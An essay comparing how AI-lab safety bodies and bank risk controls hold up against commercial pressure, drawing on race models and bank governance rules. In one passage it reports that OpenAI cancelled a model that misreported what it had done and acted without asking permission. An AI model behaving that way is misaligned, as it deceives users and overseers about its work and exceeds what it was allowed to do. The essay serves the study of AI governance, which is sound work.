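# Can safety governance inside AI labs resist commercial pressure? Evidence from the labs and from banking

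## What are safety governance structures, and what presses against them?

Safety governance structures are the bodies and rules inside a company that determine whether a product is safe enough to build, use or sell. In an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models), they include the board of directors and its committees, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, and the written policies on what happens after a bad test result. Labs created them so that somebody could stop or slow a dangerous model even when doing so is expensive. Banks built similar bodies after banking crises, and decades of evidence now show how those bodies behaved when profits were at stake.

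A lab may have a new model ready to sell, and a rival about to launch a competing one, before its testers have finished checking whether the model would help an intruder break into other people's computers. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in decides whether to wait, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can overrule that decision and halt the release. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it is less clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board on such a question.

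### Boards and what directors owe

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company. It hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the executives who run the business day to day. Shareholders elect the board in most companies. Directors usually work part-time, and most of what they know about a product comes from the executives they oversee.

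Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to take proper care over decisions and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In ordinary business, a board can still turn down a profitable product because it fears lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation, and courts will rarely second-guess it. Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

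A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists what the company's directors must weigh: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

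The law does not set how much weight directors must give each of these interests. A director who holds back a model for the sake of public safety can defend the choice, and so can a director who releases it because it may speed up medical research. ABC News noted that public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum stake, not members of the public, can sue over how directors struck the balance. So the legal form mostly lets directors put safety first if they choose to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors might mark the stock down because directors have this freedom. There is little experience to go on, since the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either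 lab.

### The right to know, to advise and to block

Companies use the word "committee" for bodies with different powers. A board committee consists of directors and has whatever authority the full board delegates to it. A management committee consists of executives, who owe their jobs to the chief executive, so the chief executive can normally override it. An advisory panel may include staff or outsiders, and nobody has to follow its advice.

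In the case of the unfinished test, it matters whether a group has a right to be informed, to advise or to block. OpenAI has an example of each. Paul Christiano, a director of the foundation since September 2026, has a right to be informed because he attends the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, has a right to advise. It assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive decides. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, has a right to block. Stokel-Walker reported that, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

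Descriptions of lab governance often fail to distinguish between these powers, which makes an expert panel sound as if it can stop the company. The powers also depend on one another. A committee with the power to block a release can't use it if it learns of the problem a week after the release. A legal right also doesn't guarantee the strength to enforce it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but four days later he was set to return.

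Much of the daily work of safety governance relies on written rules. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that must be in place before a model with that capability is released. Internal controls are the routine checks that make a company's conduct match its policy, such as a test that staff must complete before launch, a second signature, a limit on who may use a model, or a log that someone else reads. Without these controls, a framework only states what the lab intends to do, and staff under pressure to match a rival's launch could skip a required test without anyone noticing.

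### Where the pressure comes from

Commercial pressure here means any push from investors, rivals, customers, suppliers or shareholding staff to release sooner or spend less on safety. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic because it went public in November 2026 and had to disclose them. Its prominence here doesn't mean it faces the most pressure of any lab.

Investors are the familiar source of commercial pressure. Anthropic (2026) put its share offering at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so the new shareholders cannot outvote them on those, but investors have influence because the company will need to raise more money. Ortutay judged that it has ample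 cash for now but, given its spending plans, will run through it quickly if it cannot raise more.

Most of that spending goes to computing suppliers. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 shows $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The amount due within twelve months is more than four times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Anthropic owes much of the money however little customers use its models (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Delaying a model is therefore more expensive for Anthropic than for a company whose costs fall with its sales, because the data centre bill stays the same during the delay. The largest suppliers, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft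 and Musk's SpaceXAI, also develop their own models.

Customers have promised much less. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been trying to move these customers onto multi-year deals with minimum payments. Until it succeeds, customers who prefer a rival's newer model can shift their spending almost at once.

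Pressure from rivals is the hardest to quantify. Six weeks of Anthropic's revenue, at its first-half rate, is about $3.8 billion, but that figure only indicates scale, because older models keep selling while a new one waits. The larger fear is of falling behind permanently. A report summarised by Fudan University argued that a laboratory that pauses alone loses ground technically and commercially without making the world much safer, and that a pause should therefore be collective. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. OpenAI's leaders stress the benefits of competition, crediting it in *People must remain in control of the future* with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

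Staff who own shares also face these pressures through their own savings. There are few public figures on how much of each lab its employees own, but at the offering price each one per cent of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion. Employees may also hold formal power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, could overrule the trust that elects most of its directors.

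Some of the pressure supports safety governance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice (Amodei, 2026). This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's good influence, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is still plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and a lab that frightens them may lose them.

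### What would count as resisting

Almost any company will choose safety when it gives up nothing by doing so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". A lab's resistance to commercial pressure therefore has to show in actions an outsider could observe: delaying a release at the expense of revenue or a lead, cancelling a release, or keeping a rule when breaking it would have been profitable. An outsider could also observe a lab giving in, for example by cutting a test short to meet a launch date or loosening a rule in the month it starts to constrain the lab.

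In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks, Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model finished long tasks better than its predecessors, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would push ahead without asking permission. The company's own researchers raised the concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the same decision as a delay and quoted the head of safety systems saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont did not name the person or body that made the decision.

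This meets the test, with a reservation. OpenAI had at least some commercial reason to do what its safety staff wanted, because a model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) also notes that when Altman was discussing a slowdown with staff earlier that September, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down. Altman did say that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), but he argued that it was worth accepting to keep confidence in American AI companies, which is also partly a commercial reason.

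The significance of a delay also depends on what the lab delayed. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, back six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model. Amodei wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested further. He called these delays costly but gave no figure. Anthropic took these steps alone, though a month earlier Mowshowitz had read its prospectus as ruling out slowing down by itself. The company also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days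 before using a new model to help improve later ones. Keeping that rule will be stronger evidence once a rival is ahead and a two-week wait could affect Anthropic's position.

Outsiders rarely see the cases where safety governance works quietly. If a tester finds a fault and engineers fix it in time, there is no delay to report. If an executive drops a risky project at the planning stage, no product is ever announced. A committee that has never blocked a release may be powerless, or staff may take it so seriously that they bring it only models it will pass, and outsiders can't tell which. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed", Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, because companies need not make much public. Labs do publish long risk reports, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball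 singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). The known cases of restraint are therefore largely the ones that labs announced or someone leaked, so counting them gives a poor estimate of how often safety staff win.

### Why compare labs with banks

Banks face a version of the same problem. A loan or trade earns fees and bonuses this year, while any loss may come years later and fall partly on depositors or taxpayers. The bankers who want to do the deal outrank or outnumber the staff whose job is to question it. After successive crises, banks put risk specialists on their boards and gave risk officers more standing. They also adopted the three lines model, which separates the staff who take risks, those who challenge them and those who audit both. Thousands of banks made these changes to different degrees and at different times, so researchers can compare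 them. When large banks failed, official inquiries obtained their emails and minutes. No other industry offers quite this combination of similar governance structures, strong incentives to take risks and accessible records.

The comparison with banks is weaker on outside supervision. Banks have supervisors, public authorities that examine a bank from the inside and can order changes. A risk officer whom the chief executive ignores may still get support from an examiner. Labs mostly have no such authority over them. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic did so voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot refuse examiners.

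Banks' losses also appear in their accounts, so researchers can check whether banks with stronger risk committees lost less. The harm from a badly tested AI model may fall on people outside the lab and never appear in the lab's accounts. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the harm to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The worst outcomes that labs warn about, such as losing control of a model, have no loss history to base estimates on. Safety staff therefore often have to argue from test results, whereas a bank's risk officer can cite last year's defaults when arguing for a limit.

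## Why might an independent safety function give way?

Safety staff who have a separate reporting line and the right to refuse a deal may still rarely refuse one. Economists have tried to explain this by looking at what each person gains or loses by objecting, and at how much business the company loses to rivals while it waits. These explanations don't assume that anyone is dishonest or incompetent.

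### A trader and a risk manager

*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an investment firm in which a trader picks one of two assets and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. Both assets are worth the same on average, but the riskier one pays more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. Before the trader chooses, both people see a signal about which asset will succeed, which is right more than half the time.

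The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier asset even when the signal favours the safer one. The risk manager also earns something when an approved asset succeeds. But each approval uses up capital that he could have given to other traders, and he learns how scarce that capital is only after the trader has chosen. He therefore approves an asset more often when it looks likely to succeed. The trader knows this. When the signal favours the safer asset, with probability p of being right, she follows it if:

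p × (chance of approval for the safer asset) × (her bonus from it) > (1 − p) × (chance of approval for the riskier asset) × (her bonus from it)

Suppose the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and the risk manager approves the asset it favours 70 per cent of the time and the other asset 30 per cent. The trader then follows the signal unless the riskier asset would pay her more than 5.4 times as much as the safer one. If the risk manager's own reward from a successful risky asset doubles, he approves that asset 60 per cent of the time when the signal is against it, and the trader's threshold falls to 2.7 times. Most of his influence comes from the trader not proposing assets she expects him to refuse.

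Landier and colleagues found that the trader in their model is more likely to ignore the signal when her bonus rises more steeply with large gains, when the risk manager's pay does the same, or when the risky asset becomes riskier. A riskier asset has this effect even if the risk manager earns a flat wage, which makes him as independent as the model allows. So a formally independent risk manager may do his job as intended and still not change which trades the trader proposes, because her potential bonus is worth the chance of a refusal.

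The trader can also win over the risk manager, for instance with the prospect of a lucrative job on the trading side. The more she stands to gain compared with him, the more easily she can afford this. So although flat pay removes his own interest in the risky deal, it also makes him cheaper to win over. Landier and colleagues point to Société Générale, where an internal inquiry into a rogue trader's losses of about €5 billion described collusion by an employee in the office that processed the trades.

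One proposed remedy is to charge traders more for capital when the signal about a project is bad. A high enough charge always makes the trader follow the signal. Before 2008, the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting the price for how they used it. Such a charge works less well if the signal is weak or if market prices understate the risk. A lab would find the charge even harder to set, because the risk of a dangerous model has no market price.

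These bank cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, warns that a large loss doesn't prove that risk managers failed, because a bank can take a reasonable gamble and lose. Comparing many banks with stronger and weaker risk officers is a better test. In the model, both people also receive the same signal, whereas a lab's product team may know much more about an AI system than the safety staff do.

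### A release, a rival and a veto

A hypothetical example shows how the same incentives could work in a lab. A release carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the lab $1 billion and outsiders $20 billion. Delaying the release would remove the risk, but would cost the lab $40 million if there is no rival and $200 million if a rival is about to launch.

The lab's own expected loss from releasing is 5 per cent of $1 billion, or $50 million, so it delays when there is no rival and releases when there is one. The total expected loss from releasing is $1.05 billion in both cases. Delay costs the lab an extra $160 million when there is a rival, but much of that money would go to the rival rather than be lost, so the presence of a rival hardly weakens the public case for waiting.

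Suppose a safety officer now has a veto. She needs it only if the lab has a rival, because otherwise the lab wants to wait anyway. With a rival, a veto costs the lab $150 million on balance, and the lab may hold that against her. Assume she has a 20 per cent chance of losing her job if she uses the veto, and a 50 per cent chance if she approves and an accident follows. The job is worth $2 million more to her than the next best one. She also owns 0.01 per cent of the lab, so a veto lowers the expected value of her shares by $15,000.

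| Officer's position | Expected cost to her of a veto | Expected cost to her of approving | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure job, owns shares | $415,000 | $50,000 | Approve |
| Insecure job, owns shares, pays $10 million after an accident | $415,000 | $550,000 | Veto |
| Secure job (2 per cent chance of dismissal), owns shares | $55,000 | $50,000 | Approve, narrowly |
| Secure job, no shares | $40,000 | $50,000 | Veto |

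Job security removes most of the cost of a veto, but it changes her choice only if she also owns no shares. Liability has a larger effect. A $10 million penalty changes her choice on its own, but she may not have that much, and a very large penalty would make her too cautious. With a secure job, no shares and a $50 million penalty, she would block a release with a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, although the total expected loss from that release, $21 million, is less than the cost of delay even without a rival.

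These figures don't account for conscience. An officer who cares about a $1 billion expected loss to strangers may well give up $365,000 to prevent it, and labs do hire people like that. But if the chief executive appoints the officer, he can choose someone less likely to object.

### When safety pays

One objection is that the example understates what an accident would cost the lab. After a serious accident, the lab could also lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. If these losses raised its own cost above $4 billion, it would delay even with a rival, because 5 per cent of $4 billion is $200 million, the cost of delay. Four billion dollars isn't much for a company like Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion.

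At that scale, delay can also cost more than $200 million. As a rough guide, if waiting six weeks cost Anthropic its $3.8 billion of revenue for the period, the wait would be justified only if the accident would cost the company at least $76 billion, or about 5 per cent of its value. A careful board could reasonably decide to wait or not to.

The reply is strongest when customers would notice the fault, as they might have with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. But someone harmed by a weapon that a model helped build may never have been a customer. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any damage beyond the value of the company falls on other people unless, say, the law makes labs insure against it.

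### How competition makes banks take more risk

Economists who study banks have a version of the argument that safety pays. A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and its charter value is what the future profits from that licence are worth to the owners, who lose them if the bank fails. Suppose a bank can take a gamble that earns $60 million half the time and destroys the bank the other half. If the charter is worth $100 million, the gamble loses the owners $20 million on average, so they refuse it. If competition cuts the charter's value to $40 million, the same gamble earns them $10 million on average, so they take it.

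Keeley (1990) used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance fund charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk, so banks had a reason to gamble from the start. Keeley hypothesized that limits on competition had kept charters valuable, and that banks took more risk and held less capital once competition eroded that value. His test, set out earlier in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley, 1988), covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He found that falling charter values went with rising risk.

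Later work has made the link between competition and bank risk less certain. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the evidence in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* and called it "mixed". They also showed that banks can become riskier as their markets grow more concentrated. One reason is that banks with little competition charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest may take bigger risks to pay it. *Competition and risk taking in banking* (2019) presents a model in which thinner profits can make a bank more careful because it is closer to failure, though competition still makes banking less stable overall.

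This suggests that the lab with the most to lose has the strongest incentive to be safe, and that a lab falling behind is the greater concern. Charter value is a weaker safeguard in AI than in banking, though, because a supervisor can close a failed bank and wipe out its owners' claim on future profits, whereas a lab that causes an accident may keep operating.

### Models of an AI race

In the charter value argument, competition matters because it reduces what a bank has to lose. AI race models add a reward for finishing first. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that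 its project succeeds, and failure means disaster.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. For two teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

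In this model, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when two teams with full enmity can see each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster hurts every team equally. The winner therefore cuts safety even though it has as much to lose as anyone else. Harm to people outside the teams would be a further reason for concern.

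In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

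The outcome depends on how large the disaster risk is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing flat out is no longer stable, and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety without any government involvement.
- Between these levels, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In one example, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both held back. But if the leading firm slows down temporarily while its rival races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is small, but it still makes slowing down alone the worse choice.

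This is the best theoretical support for the argument that safety is profitable, since the firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh add that counting harm to outsiders would make restraint even easier. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy meant to produce restraint, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

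Secrecy also weakens restraint because labs often have internal models that rivals can't see until release. The longer the gap before release, the bigger the lead a lab can build by speeding up unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track internal models. Armstrong's result suggests the opposite because the teams in his analysis can't use what they learn to reward restraint or respond to a breach. Real labs release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond in these ways seems closer to their situation.

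Even labs that can see what their rivals are doing may keep racing if they don't trust each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled firms that each suspect the other might never stop. In their model, firms race until disaster if trust is low enough. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can even backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first.

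*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the commercial pressure with a model of three labs, each deciding how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

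A month's delay is worthwhile for the three labs together if it lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. For a lab racing the others, the reduction must be at least 8.3 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas under a common limit on research they would take 69 months with a 6 per cent chance.

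If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule. A safety officer who persuades her lab to slow down may therefore achieve much less than she hoped. Better safety work also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs sped up, and the risk fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan drew the same lesson for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight but accepted no limit on speed.

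Gan's figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, and the finding that the contest matters most partly follows from that choice. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the racing lab's hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points, and a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent.

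### Staff and suppliers who share the profits

Race models treat each lab as a single decision-maker. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, is about the people who push a lab to race. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" to describe how publicly traded companies lose their social commitments. A bidder offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to run it less responsibly and more profitably. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't settle the matter, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who want to keep control adopt the profitable strategy before a bidder can.

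The usual defences move power from shareholders to a protected board or a controlling owner. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. According to the chapter, they then gave large stakes in future profits to "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers they can't do without. An unhappy shareholder can sell or sue, but researchers can leave together and a supplier can cut off access to its computers. Altman told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The staff who threatened to quit after his dismissal in 2023 held shares in a company whose valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year.

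The chapter describes its explanation of why OpenAI's board gave way as speculation. Owning shares also doesn't explain everything that employees do. For example, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led the company to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to make a slower pace possible. Their call is as consistent with the race models as with conscience, because a slowdown at every lab would hurt the value of an employee's shares less than a slowdown at her lab alone.

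The argument also needs updating for Anthropic, which was a private company when the chapter appeared. It now has ordinary shareholders again, although its founders hold a majority of the votes, which should protect it from the kind of bid Hart and Zingales had in mind. It still needs staff and computing power.

One response is to pay people differently. Staff on a plain salary have reason to prefer a stable employer to a risky one, which supports paying safety staff in cash. The model of the trader and the risk manager supports this too. Startups rarely have enough cash to pay everyone that way, so the chapter considers shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. A board that has itself drifted would be a poor judge of whether the company has met them, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. The worst harms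 might also appear long after three years, but few recruits would agree to wait much longer for their pay.

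## What controls did banks build after their crises?

Large banks divide the power to accept a risk among people with different bosses, so that the person who profits from a dangerous trade cannot approve it alone. Most already had risk managers and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. Since then, regulators have pushed banks to give those people more authority, direct access to the board and some protection from the executives they challenge.

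A common template is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards for banks worldwide but can't enforce them, so each country decides how to apply them. The committee has also published a draft restatement, the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). At banks that serve the public, the draft ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors. The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation no such ranking.

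### What happens when a desk breaks its limit

Suppose a bank sets a $20 million limit on its government bond desk's value at risk, here an estimate of the loss that the desk should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. On Monday the estimate is $17 million. By Tuesday evening it has risen to $23 million because bond prices have started to swing more widely, even though the traders have bought nothing.

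The traders should notice first. In the three lines model, they and their managers are the first line, which owns the risk and has to report it. Staff in the risk function, the second line, run their own calculation so that the bank doesn't have to rely on the first line's honesty or attention. An automatic warning set at, say, $16 million would have alerted the risk staff on Monday.

The desk can now sell bonds until the estimate falls below $20 million, or its head can ask for a temporary exception, perhaps up to $25 million for five days. He might argue that selling in a falling market would lock in a loss. The Basel Committee's draft doesn't specify who should decide, so each bank sets its own rules. Typically a senior risk manager can approve a small excess and the chief risk officer a larger one, but only the board or its risk committee can approve one that takes the whole bank past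 the risk the board has agreed to accept. Under the draft, risk staff may order the desk to cut its position. If the bank allows a temporary excess instead, risk staff must report any material exception to the board and keep monitoring the position.

The board should learn of the breach from two sources. The chief risk officer reports breaches to the board's risk committee, and senior management has a separate duty to tell the board about them. A single executive therefore can't easily hide the breach from the board. Large national banks in the United States also need a procedure for when and how to tell their regulator.

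Months later, internal auditors, the third line, may pick this breach out of the log. They check whether the person who approved the exception had the authority, whether the exception ended after five days, and whether the risk committee heard about it. Their report goes to the board's audit committee, and management may not interfere with it.

A $5 million exception may be harmless on its own. If ten desks each get one in the same week, the bank could carry up to $50 million of extra risk, and no desk head would know. So the risk function has to add up exposures across the whole bank as well as check each desk.

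The traders, the risk manager and the auditor can each do their part without anyone asking whether the bank should own the bonds. The traders may take the risk manager's signature as proof that the position is safe. The risk manager may assume that the traders know their market, and the auditor may check only that the signature is there. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that the model had blurred responsibility and that much of the work had become box-ticking. It also found that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Two years later, the Basel Committee kept the three lines but put more weight on the standing of the people in them.

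### The board's part

The $20 million limit starts with the board's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed to accept. The board approves a written statement of that appetite, partly in numbers, such as a maximum loss relative to the bank's capital. The chief risk officer then turns the statement into limits for each business. A bank that could survive a $3 billion loss might set its appetite at $1 billion and divide that among its desks.

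The board sets the bank's risk appetite before it knows what any particular trade would earn, so the head of the bond desk has to argue against a number the directors have already chosen. But directors can also raise that number, and commercial pressure can influence them when they do. The Basel draft tells boards to consider the "competitive and regulatory landscape", along with the bank's long-term interests, when they set their risk appetite.

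The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, led the Federal Reserve to require a risk committee at large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. A risk committee is a group of directors who oversee the risks a company takes. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, this must be the committee's only job. The committee must approve the company's risk policies, meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions.

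The committee's chair can't have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. These are low minimums, since one expert and an independent chair are enough to meet them. The Basel draft goes further and calls for a majority of independent members.

Such a committee rarely sees an individual trade before it happens. Its influence comes mainly from approving the policies everyone else must follow and from its relationship with the chief risk officer.

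### A risk officer who is hard to dismiss

The chief risk officer heads the second line. Several of the Basel provisions protect her from the threat of dismissal that the safety officer faced in the lab example:

- She reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet them without executives in the room.
- She has no responsibility for earning revenue and, in principle, holds no other executive post.
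- The board or its risk committee approves her appointment, pay, budget and dismissal.
- If she loses the post, the bank announces it publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor.

A chief executive can still remove her, but he has to persuade the board, and the bank then has to explain the decision to an outsider with power over it. That makes it harder to remove her quietly for saying no.

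The Federal Reserve's rule gives a bank's chief risk officer less protection than the Basel principles do. According to the eCFR text, the officer must report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the bank's risks. The section doesn't cover dismissal. US banks can adopt the stronger Basel protections, but the rule doesn't require them to.

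At some banks the chief risk officer sits on the committee that approves large loans. She learns more about the loans that way, but if she votes for one, she may be reluctant to criticise it when it goes bad. The Basel draft notes that some banks therefore prefer to give her only a veto, which lets her stop a loan without ever having to approve one.

Her staff also review new products. The Basel draft says a bank should delay a product until it can manage the product's risks. This is the closest equivalent in bank governance to a rule for holding back an AI model until its safety tests are finished.

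### Effective challenge

The bond desk could also end its breach without selling any bonds. Its traders could argue that the model overstates the risk and propose a new one that estimates the value at risk at $18 million, which is within the desk's limit. The new model might be better, but the traders shouldn't be the ones to decide that.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The regulators said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who lacks competence may miss a fault, one with the wrong incentives may not report it, and one without influence may report it and be ignored.

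Validators examine the reasoning and data behind a model and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model estimates the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only one day in a hundred, the desk's losses should exceed that estimate on about two or three days in a trading year of 250 days. If they exceed it on ten days, the model is probably understating the risk. This comparison takes time, so validators have to judge a new model partly on past data, which may not include a crisis.

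On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it gives more weight to how rigorous a review is than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

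The larger change is that supervisors will no longer criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. A validator who objects to the bond desk's new model can therefore no longer warn her boss that examiners will criticise the bank for that alone. A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided that it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

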